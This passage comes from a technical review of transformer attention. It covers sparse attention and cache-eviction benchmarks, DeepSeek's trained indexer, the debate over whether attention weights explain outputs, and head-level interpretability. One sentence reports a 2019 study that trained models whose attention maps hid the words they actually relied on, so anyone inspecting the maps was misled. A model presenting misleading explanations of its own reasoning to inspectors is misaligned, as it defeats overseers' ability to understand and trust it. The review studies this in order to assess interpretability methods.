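Unlike the oracle test, these experiments can fail for two reasons: the task may need more tokens than the method keeps, or the method may keep the wrong ones. Joshi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *SOCKET*, provide figures that help to separate the two. They compared several selection methods on Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral, with texts of 32,000 tokens. The table shows scores on RULER tasks when each method keeps about 2% of the tokens:

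| Method | Find one entry among many similar ones | Follow chains of variable assignments | Find the most frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 94.3 |
| PQCache | 82.6 | 100 | 89.8 |
| SOCKET | 82 | 100 | 91.1 |
| Quest | 64 | 100 | 95.6 |
| Double Sparsity | 4 | 88.4 | 85.6 |
| MagicPig | 0 | 93.3 | 90.5 |

Two of the methods score above 80 on the retrieval task with 2% of the tokens, so 2% is often enough for this task. The scores near zero must therefore come from poor selection. *CSAttention* supports this explanation, reporting that when a method keeps very few tokens, its accuracy closely follows the share of the true top tokens it finds.

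The results also show that finding the most frequent words, an aggregation task, holds up under every method, which complicates the idea that sparse attention preserves retrieval but not aggregation. This is probably because a frequent word occurs many times, so a method can miss most of its occurrences and still get the ranking right. But if a method misses an entry that occurs only once, or the only purchase in a chapter that the model must check for purchases, the model has no other occurrence to rely on.

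Many methods drop tokens only while the model is writing its answer. *CSAttention*, for example, computes full attention while the model reads the prompt. At 95% sparsity it averaged 52.04 on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks that includes summaries, compared with 52.41 for full attention. But before it drops any tokens, the small weights have already moved information between positions in the prompt. The later tokens may hold a partial summary of the whole text, so the result understates what the small weights contribute.

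### Deleting tokens before the question arrives

Skipping a token for one query saves time, but the token still occupies memory. To free that memory, a method must delete the token's key and value from the cache, which is called eviction. SnapKV, for instance, ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the last part of the prompt, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and evicts the rest.

The error identity has limited use here because the omitted mass depends on the query. Suppose a contract clause has a weight of 0.0001 when the method deletes it, but would have had a weight of 0.9 for a later question about that clause. The omitted mass then rises from almost none of the total to most of it. The method can't compute this error when it deletes the clause because it doesn't yet have the later query, and by the time that query arrives, the key is gone.

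In a comparison by Nawrot and colleagues, Quest tolerated more sparsity on most tasks than SnapKV and Ada-SnapKV, which evict tokens. Quest keeps the full cache and chooses new blocks of tokens for each query, so tokens it skips for one query remain available for later ones. However, Ada-SnapKV, which chooses single tokens rather than whole blocks, did better than Quest at retrieval among random symbols.

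Yang and Li tried to soften the loss with CertKV, a method that replaces each head's evicted tokens with one averaged key and value. They compared it with four other methods at equal cache sizes. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B with half of the cache evicted, and the RULER column averages over lengths from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens:

| Method | LongBench-v2 | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 26.8 | 81.6 |
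| CertKV | 26.8 | 81.8 |
| Ada-KV | 26.6 | 81.8 |
| SnapKV | 27.0 | 81.2 |
| PyramidKV | 18.1 | 79.9 |
| StreamingLLM | 27.0 | 46.4 |

StreamingLLM, Xiao and colleagues' method of keeping only the first and the most recent tokens, lowers the tested model's score by 35 points on RULER but not at all on LongBench-v2. LongBench-v2 questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25, and the model barely does better than that with its full cache. Its score had little room to fall, so LongBench-v2 can't show how much eviction hurts the model.

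The gains of CertKV over Ada-KV and SnapKV are within the margin of error. When Yang and Li varied how CertKV summarises evicted tokens and divides memory among heads, no variant was clearly better than another. But the Llama model's stored cache did shrink tenfold at 64,000 tokens, from 8.59 to 0.86 gigabytes.

### When dropping tokens improves the output

In a retrieval task, the small weights can add noise, so closeness to full attention isn't always the right standard. Yang and Li analyse this in a model where one planted token carries the useful value and all the other tokens have normally distributed scores and random values around a common average.

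For example, suppose 100,000 ordinary tokens have standard normal scores and the planted token has a score of 8. The highest ordinary score is typically only about 4.4, but there are so many ordinary tokens that full attention gives the planted token just 1.8% of the weight. If the head keeps only the top 20 tokens, the planted token's weight rises to about 77%. The omitted mass is 98%, so this would be a terrible approximation by the earlier standard.

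Whether dropping low-weight tokens makes the output worse depends on the target. Let D be the distance between the planted value and the average of the ordinary values, and ignore the random noise in the averages. If the task is to retrieve the planted value, dropping the low-weight tokens reduces the error from 0.98D to 0.23D. If the task is to average the ordinary values, dropping them raises the error from 0.02D to 0.77D.

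Between these extremes, the target can be a mixture with a share α of the planted value. Top-k attention is better than full attention once α exceeds the midpoint between the planted token's weights under the two methods, which is about 0.4 in this example. The theorem requires the planted token's score to be high enough for top-k to keep it, and the other kept tokens to share their weight fairly evenly so that their random values average out.

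In simulations with these properties, the better of the two methods switched where the theorem predicts. Yang and Li then estimated a similar mixture parameter for real retrieval and aggregation tasks, but it did not predict which method would win. With an ordinary trained model, full attention and top-k attention were statistically indistinguishable. The theorem shows how dropping tokens could help, but there is little evidence that it often does in practice. Ministral's scores don't follow the pattern either. Its clearest gain from sparse attention was on the word-frequency task, where SOCKET scored 98 with 5% of the tokens and full attention scored 94.3.

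### DeepSeek's trained sparse attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek has released several models that learn which tokens to read. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small additional network, the lightning indexer, that scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I_ts = Σ_h w_th ReLU(q_th · k_s)

The indexer has its own short queries q and keys k, and the weights w determine how much each of its heads h counts. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, about 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. The indexer still scores the whole text, but each score takes much less computation than full attention.

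DeepSeek started from a model with full attention, V3.1-Terminus, and trained it in two stages. For the first 2.1 billion tokens of text, it froze the model and trained only the indexer to match the attention weights, summed over all heads. It then turned on token selection and trained both the model and the indexer for another 944 billion tokens. The indexer continued to learn from the attention weights, while the main model learned from its errors in predicting text.

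Training thus teaches the indexer to find tokens with large attention weights, regardless of how important their values are. All heads share its selection, so a token that matters to only one head has little influence on what the indexer learns. During the long second stage, the main model can compensate, for example by storing information in tokens that the indexer will select.

V3.2-Exp, the experimental version of V3.2 with the same architecture, performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus on standard benchmarks. Users who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them rated the two almost equally. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. But it had trained on almost a trillion more tokens, which could have offset a loss from sparse attention.

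*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds compression. In some layers, the model condenses every four tokens into one entry (a ratio given in Hugging Face's article *DeepSeek-V4*), and the indexer then selects among the entries. Other layers condense the text much further and read all the resulting entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller version, V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers read a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens.

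In a text of a million tokens, the selecting layers read about 0.2% of their entries, while the others read all of their roughly 7,800 entries. Both kinds of layer also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. Most tokens therefore still contribute, if only as part of an average, much as they do in CertKV's tail summary. At this length, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs.

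For V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, DeepSeek dropped the heavily compressed layers and the initial stage of full attention, training the model with sparse attention from the start (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). The model's indexers select 512 entries, and many layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. In the second half of the network, one layer searches the whole text and passes on a pool of candidates, such as 16,384 positions, from which later layers can select their own entries. DeepSeek found that using a single selection for the whole network limits performance.

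Before further training for specific tasks, V4.1-Flash matched the larger V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The two models differ in training data and much of their design, and both use sparse attention, so the comparison doesn't measure what full attention would have added.

Faster versions of the indexer add another approximation. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures such methods by recall, the share of the indexer's top entries that they find. A method with 100% recall would make the same choices as the indexer, so it would also miss any relevant token that the indexer misses.

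V4.1-Flash is evidence that a model can work well while reading few entries at a time, but it is weak evidence about models trained with full attention, which may rely on small attention weights.

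## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

If a model still answers well after its small attention weights are removed, it can do that task without them, but this doesn't show that the tokens with large weights explain any particular answer. People often draw that conclusion when they colour the words of a text by weight and read the darkest ones as the reasons for the output. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces a model's output back to the passages responsible for it, describes a simple baseline that averages the attention weights between a passage and the output. In this baseline, a larger weight counts as a stronger influence.

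If attention weights explain a model's output, removing the tokens with large weights should change the output or at least make it less likely.

### Faithful, plausible and unique explanations

A faithful explanation reflects the computation that produced the output, while a plausible one makes sense to a person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third criterion, utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals, such as deciding when to trust an answer.

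Suppose a classifier of film reviews has learned to call a review negative whenever it mentions a certain director. An explanation that highlights the word "boring" would be plausible but not faithful to how the model made its decision. Highlighting the director's name would be faithful, though readers would find it puzzling. Attention maps are risky because people tend to check whether they are plausible, which does not show whether they are faithful.

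An output can also have more than one valid explanation. If a review contains both "awful" and "boring", and either word is enough for a negative label, an attention map that highlights only "awful" shows one valid reason but omits the other. Removing only "awful" would leave the label unchanged because "boring" is still there, but removing both words would reverse it.

### Shuffled and alternative weights

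The main dispute over attention as explanation, which began in 2019, is partly dated because it mostly concerned small text classifiers built on recurrent networks. A typical classifier uses an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, to produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a label. Each text therefore has only one row of attention weights, compared with the thousands or millions that a language model computes.

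In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other is leave-one-out, the change in the output when the word is removed. To measure agreement, they used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

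On film reviews from IMDb, attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37, which means they ranked about 68% of word pairs in the same order. For attention and leave-one-out, τ was about 0.30. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was 0.14 or lower. But when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the τ between attention and gradients on IMDb rose to 0.65. An LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about other words, so a weight on that vector isn't a weight on the word alone.

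In a long text, most pairs consist of two unimportant words, and their order may be mostly noise. The rankings could therefore agree on the few words that matter and still have a low τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average.

Their other experiments changed only the attention weights in the trained model. They shuffled each row 100 times and found many texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling hardly affected the prediction. They also searched for the row that differed most from the original while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original row put a large weight on "waste" and the alternative put it on "was", but the prediction stayed the same. On many texts, the alternative row was about as different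 from the original as two rows can be.

The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, moving the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the record are enough to establish the diagnosis.

These results are less surprising because attention weights matter little when the vectors they multiply are similar. Mohankumar and colleagues later found that an LSTM's vectors are highly similar to one another, as Bastings and Filippova recount in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020).

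### Erasing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights identify which vectors entering the attention layer matter, which is an easier test than whether they identify which of the original words matter. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and reran the last layer.

In 8–12% of texts given to models that attend to whole sentences, erasing the largest weight changed the label but erasing a random one did not. The reverse happened in only 1–3% of texts, so the size of a weight carries some information. Neither erasure changed the label in 84–90% of texts, partly because texts can be redundant. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences.

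Serrano and Smith then erased vectors in order of attention weight, largest first, until the label changed. For comparison, they also erased them in order of gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight affects the decision. In every model whose vectors contained information from other words, the gradient order changed the label sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Ordering the vectors by weight multiplied by gradient often worked slightly better still.

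Many models kept predicting the same label until most of the vectors had been removed, even when they attended to hundreds of words and only a few had large weights. In those cases, the many vectors with small weights were enough to support the decision, so a list of the top words would have explained it poorly. When each vector contained information about only its own word, the label changed after far fewer removals, and ranking the vectors by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better.

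### The reply: weights belong to a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the alternative weights in these searches. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, but a real model must use the same learned parameters to produce the weights for every text. An IMDb review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so it is easy to find other weights that give the same number.

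Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one explanation of an output and that others may exist. A different row of attention weights that produces the same output doesn't make the original explanation false.

Their first experiment tested whether the tasks needed attention by training models with all the attention weights fixed to be equal. On a news-topic task, this lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The original weights can hardly explain the predictions on a task like this, and finding that shuffling them has no effect here is not evidence about tasks where attention matters.

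They then tested whether the weights carry information about individual words. They imposed the LSTM's attention weights on a simpler model that processes each word separately and so has no access to context. The table gives F1 scores, and the last column uses alternative weights from a model described below:

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, alternative weights |
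|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped the simple model on every task, so they are not arbitrary. They also helped more than the weights the simple model learned for itself.

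Wiegreffe and Pinter produced the alternative weights by training a second LSTM to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. A setting in the loss controlled how much weight the difference received. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical rows and 0.69 for rows that put no weight on the same words. On IMDb, the second model reached an average difference of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original. On the diabetes task, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a difference of 0.646.

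Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that this is less extreme than what the separate searches found. But the IMDb result strengthens the original warning, because it comes from a properly trained model. Two such models can agree on nearly every review while their attention maps highlight mostly different words.

The poor scores in the last column don't show whether the second model's weights are faithful. That model's LSTM could have moved information about "awful" into the vector for "the", and the model could then have attended to "the". That information is missing from the simple model's vector for "the", which represents only that word. The test therefore measures whether the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, not whether the model's own output depended on the vectors it attended to.

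Later work found limits in the search for alternative attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that training the second model to copy the first model's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards similar attention. It also notes that a very different row of attention weights may be another valid explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and could not produce different attention weights. That fits the idea that attention weights can vary less when a task requires selecting particular words. However, a failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists.

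*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) went further and trained models whose actual attention weights are misleading. The training reduced the attention on words that the models were not supposed to use, but the models continued to rely on them. Anyone who checked the attention weights for these words would have wrongly concluded that the models did not use them.

### What remains of both positions

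The experiments show that a large attention weight does not prove influence on the output. In many of these classifiers, removing the most heavily weighted vector did not change the predicted label, and trained models with nearly the same predictions could have very different attention weights.

Even if other attention weights would have produced the same output, that doesn't mean attention explains nothing, because the actual weights may still have helped produce it. For example, if most of the weight is on "awful", and "boring" has a similar vector, moving that weight to "boring" leaves the output unchanged, but the original output still came mostly from the vector at "awful".

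The two sides also agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both views imply that a picture of the weights is a misleading explanation if shuffling those weights never changes the output. Jain and Wallace would say the weights fail as an explanation, while Wiegreffe and Pinter would say the task is a poor test of attention because it doesn't need attention.

### The case for measuring inputs directly

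Bastings and Filippova argue that the debate overlooked the purpose of the explanation. Most of these papers implicitly address model developers who want to know which input words mattered. Developers need faithfulness more than plausibility, and researchers have designed other methods for this purpose. These methods follow the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step, after the vectors have mixed information from several words.

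The simplest way to measure how much each word contributes to the output is to remove the words one at a time and measure the change. For n words, this takes n + 1 runs of the model. Gradient methods need much less computation because one forward and one backward pass cover all the words, but the gradient alone can be misleading. Suppose the output contains the term 3x, where x is a feature of some word. The gradient with respect to x is always 3, which correctly measures the output's sensitivity to x. But if x is zero in this text, it contributes nothing to the output, and multiplying the gradient by the input correctly gives zero.

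Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them as the explanation instead. They accept that attention may serve other purposes, such as helping people do a task faster.

The alternatives to attention weights also have problems. Removing a word can produce an input unlike the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the word was important. Scoring each word separately also can't show that two words matter only in combination. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address the first problem by training their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so inputs with missing tokens are normal for it. Most existing language models aren't trained this way.

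Some researchers combine attention with gradients. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, keeps only the positive gradients, and averages over heads and layers. This resembles the product that did well for Serrano and Smith. Unlike the weight alone, the gradient indicates whether increasing the weight would raise the output.

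### Raising attention to function words

The question is harder to answer for a language model, which has many layers of attention and produces a new output at every token. Dangal and Shakya tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens, help four small models retain earlier context. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of all these tokens before softmax, in every head and layer.

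At the largest setting, the attention on function tokens five positions back rose by 16–24%. The effects differed between models:

| Model | Repeated runs | Effect of more attention to function tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 2 | Harm of up to 5.0 percentage points |
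| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Gain of up to 2.8 points at short distances, harm of up to 1.5 at longer ones |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't drive it, and that function tokens matter through the information in their vectors. The evidence is thin. Two runs are too few for either Llama model, and the researchers themselves treat the harm in the larger one as preliminary. They verified the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", and their only formula for it measures how attention falls with distance, so it is unclear how directly the effects reflect the models' predictions.

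The 16–24% rise is also puzzlingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so in a row where function tokens hold 30% of the weight, each of their weights should rise by about 150%. The starting value for OPT, 0.0113, is the same as the paper's average for all tokens five positions back, so the measurement may include tokens other than function tokens. If so, the intervention was stronger than 16–24% suggests. It also took weight away from all other tokens, including the attention sink, which could do harm regardless of what function tokens contribute.

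Even a clear result from increasing attention to a token would not test the claim that outputs depend on highly attended tokens, because a model may depend on a token but already attend to it enough that more attention won't help.

Dangal and Shakya also tested how well models retrieve a name from among similar facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, the OPT model ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 58.5%. Attention also fell more steeply with distance in the Llama model, by 90% compared with 82%, so the less accurate model was the one you would expect from attention, although the paper presents the result as the opposite. Better evidence for the paper's conclusion is that both models retrieved more accurately at 80 tokens than at 10, even though their attention was much lower. However, the spacing between the facts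 changed along with the distance, so the improvement may not be due to distance alone.

### Learning which heads predict the effect of removal

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from a method that doesn't treat all heads alike. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define influence by removal. A passage influenced an answer if the model gives that answer a lower probability without the passage. Their method, AT2, predicts this effect from attention weights:

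score(p) = Σ_h θ_h A_h(p)

Here A_h(p) is the total weight that head h gives to passage p, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The sum runs over every head in every layer, and θ_h is a learned number that determines how much head h counts. Training starts with all θ_h equal, which gives the usual average over heads.

To learn these numbers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples. In each, they removed a random half of the input tokens by preventing every head from attending to them, and recorded the probability of the original answer. They did this 32 times per example, then adjusted the θ_h until the scores of the remaining tokens predicted these probabilities as well as possible.

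They tested the method on summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. They also used it to trace the answers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model back to its written reasoning. One test removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Another compared the predicted and actual effects of removing random pieces.

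On both tests, AT2 beat the average over heads. It also did about as well as a method that removes random parts of each new text many times and fits a separate model to the results, which takes much more computation. Both results held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging over heads worked poorly. AT2 worked about as well when the 2,000 examples came from a general dataset as when they came from the task itself.

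In one example, the model had to find the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. The head with the largest coefficient attended to clearly relevant words, but averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word. The average hid useful information that was present in the attention weights.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights. The slower method needs at least 32 runs per answer for similar accuracy, so AT2 uses less computation overall after about 2,000 answers.

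AT2 also beat a gradient method, but that method adds up the sizes of the gradients without multiplying them by the inputs, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. The result therefore doesn't refute Bastings and Filippova. A comparison with one of the methods they describe for measuring contribution would be more informative.

The success of AT2 supports a modest version of the original claim, that some heads' weights predict which passages a model depended on. Researchers had to remove text thousands of times to identify those heads, so the weights alone didn't explain the output. AT2 also uses the same coefficient for a head in every text, though the head may matter much more or less than usual for a particular answer.

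Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two further limits. Because the scores add up, they miss cases where passages matter only together. Attention also helps produce the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model chooses. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to words that support each of them, including some that are not reasons for writing "cat". The method also uses only the weights. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contributions, which take the value vectors into account, might be better inputs, though they would take more computation.

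Removal tests measure whether a passage influenced an answer, which is different from whether it supports the answer. If a passage states that Paris is the capital of France, a model that already knows this may give the same answer without it. In that case, the passage supports the answer but has little influence on it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that the usual tests measure changes in probability and don't directly check whether the answer is correct, so a passage with a good score isn't necessarily a good citation.

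### What to check before relying on a concentrated row

A row with one large weight is useful evidence about an output if removal experiments on similar texts have shown that the head's weights predict influence. It is weaker evidence if nobody has tested the head, and a large weight on an attention sink usually gives no information about the text's content. Even in a reliable head, the heavily weighted token affects the answer only if its value vector contributes to the head's output and that output affects the answer.

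The right intervention depends on what one wants to conclude:

| Conclusion | Intervention |
|---|---|
| This head used information from this position | Set that one weight to zero, rescale the others, and measure the change in the answer's probability |
| The answer depended on this passage | Remove the passage from the input, or replace it with a neutral one |
| The answer took its content from this word | Change the word and check that the answer changes to match |

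In the football example, the answer is 21 yards. If someone changes "21" to "19" in the report and the model then answers 19, the model took its answer from that number. This is stronger evidence than a drop in the probability of "21" after the number is deleted, because damaging the sentence could also lower that probability. Damage alone would be unlikely to make the model answer 19.

The effect of removing the passage with the most attention needs to be compared with the effect of removing another passage of the same length. If the first removal lowers the probability of the answer no more than the second, the attention weights have not identified an especially important passage. If neither removal has an effect, the text may state the same fact twice, so it is worth removing both statements at once.

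Testing every passage in a long text separately takes many runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to estimate the effects of all single removals at once, under an assumption about how stable the model is. Attention scores can also reduce the number of runs by helping to choose which passages to test. Testing each of 200 passages takes 201 runs, but testing only the ten with the highest scores takes 11. A passage that receives little direct attention may still have influenced the answer through other tokens that absorbed its content in earlier layers, so a careful test also removes some of the low-scoring passages, preferably all of them at once.

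## What an attention pattern leaves out about a head

To work out what a head does, researchers often start with its attention pattern, the full set of its attention rows for a text. The pattern doesn't show why some tokens scored highly or what the head copied from them, and the same head may do something else in another text.

### Induction heads

Reading attention patterns has worked best for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions Marta Quill and later repeats "Marta". At the second "Marta", an induction head attends to "Quill", the token that followed "Marta" the first time, and makes "Quill" more likely to come next. If the current token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

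Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, discovered induction heads in a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks and found that the behaviour takes two heads in different layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, so at "Quill" it adds the information that the previous token was "Marta". In the second layer, the query at the second "Marta" matches the keys of tokens that came after "Marta", so the induction head attends to "Quill" and copies it. The two heads form a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out a behaviour. A one-layer model can't contain this circuit, because the second head needs the output of the first.

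Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence, and raise that token's probability. Using random tokens rules out heads that only exploit which words often occur together. They also argue that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as it reads more text. They rate their evidence as strong for small attention-only models but correlational for large models.

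An induction head's attention pattern often explains a prediction well, but it doesn't show the previous-token head that the induction head relies on. Gradients can miss that head too. Suppose "Marta Quill" appears early in a text, and at a later "Marta" the induction head puts nearly all its weight on "Quill". A tiny change to the key for "Quill" then barely changes that weight. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the first "Marta" therefore gets little credit, although the induction head couldn't have found "Quill" without it.

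### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues divide every head into a QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it passes on. (In these two names, "circuit" just means a product of two learned matrices.) Let x_i be the vector at the current position and x_j the vector at an earlier one. Leaving aside biases and the rotation of queries and keys, the score is

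s_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d

where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. Softmax turns the scores into weights a_j, and token j then contributes

a_j W_OV x_j

to the head's output, where W_OV combines the value and output matrices. (W_OV x_j is the projected value vector ṽ_j from earlier.) An attention pattern contains only the weights a_j. It therefore shows the result of the QK circuit but nothing about the OV circuit.

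If the OV circuit in the Marta example had the opposite sign, the head would make "Quill" less likely, but its attention pattern would be the same. Real models contain both kinds of behaviour. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains thousands of small units to replace a model's attention layers. Some units copy earlier tokens, while another attends to the earlier subject of a text and makes the model less likely to repeat it.

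The division also explains some odd errors in one-layer models. A head that attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" can help the model complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the OV circuit receives only the vector for "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely either way. The head therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

In larger models, the QK circuit can match properties much more abstract than token identity. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for studying heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model. In one poem, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The attention score comes mainly from a match between the vowel sounds of the two rhyming words. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head.

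### When a token holds information about other tokens

In the first layer, the vector at a position represents only the token there and perhaps its place in the text. By later layers, attention has added information from other positions. A head can then attend to a position because of this added information, which may have little to do with the token there.

Luger and colleagues describe a head that often attends between places. In one text, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written Zambia-related information at "a". The later head was responding to that information.

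This head seems to attend to places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of them, the attention weight from the country's name was higher on the foreign city than on any of the other four. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" in the original text, the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the head ignores places that match. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10.

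But the mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the median weight was only 0.27 with the other African countries in place of Ivory Coast. The log-odds of the weight are the margin between the score of "a" and the combined score of all the other tokens. Changing the country to Zambia lowers this margin by 4.3, and changing it to a typical other country lowers it by 2.9. Something particular to Ivory Coast must therefore account for much of the original weight. The swaps also changed only the query side. Replacing "chikumbuso" with a word unconnected to any country would test more directly whether the information at "a" came from "chikumbuso".

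Attention rollout was an early attempt to track how information mixes across layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights of all the heads in a layer into one matrix W. To allow for the residual stream, they use

A = ½W + ½I

where I is the identity matrix, which keeps every position's information in place. Multiplying these matrices from the first layer to the last gives each input token's estimated share of the final vector.

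"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. The test replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, where little information has mixed between words, the correlation for the raw weights was much higher, at 0.69.

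That model had no causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in models that have one. An attention sink makes this bias extreme. If every position gave 71% of its attention to the first token in every layer, rollout would assign nearly 99% of the information to that token after ten layers. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its results as describing the product of the matrices, not how the model's internal vectors change.

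Rollout also treats all information as content to pass along. In the Marta example, it follows a path from the second "Marta" through "Quill" to the first "Marta", and counts the first "Marta" as part of what the induction head copied, although that token mainly determined where the head attended. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying two heads' patterns is correct when the later head copies what the earlier head moved, but not when the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries or keys.

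### Heads with more than one behaviour

A correct account of what a head does in one text may not describe what it does in others. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head that previous work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one. On a broad sample of texts, they found two other behaviours. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The head also links the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

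These three behaviours probably aren't versions of one general rule, because the head's queries, keys and outputs for them form three separate groups. A head can combine unrelated jobs because its output has many dimensions, so later layers can separate the results. When the researchers tested the rule for years by trying each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. None of the patterns they had looked at had suggested this limit.

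A narrow task can also make a head seem more specialised than it is. Another head in the same model was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. It also copied relevant content in dialogues and in sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues think its one broad function is to help the model repeat something from the context, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

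The head in the Zambia example follows a simple rule on the 185 test sentences, but many ordinary texts that activate it don't clearly fit that rule. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general. They studied only a few heads, which they chose because they were interesting, so how often the two differ remains uncertain. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) makes a related criticism of naming heads after the task on which researchers found them. Cataloguing heads this way presents them as separate types and hides how they are related.

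### Explaining a score with pairs of features

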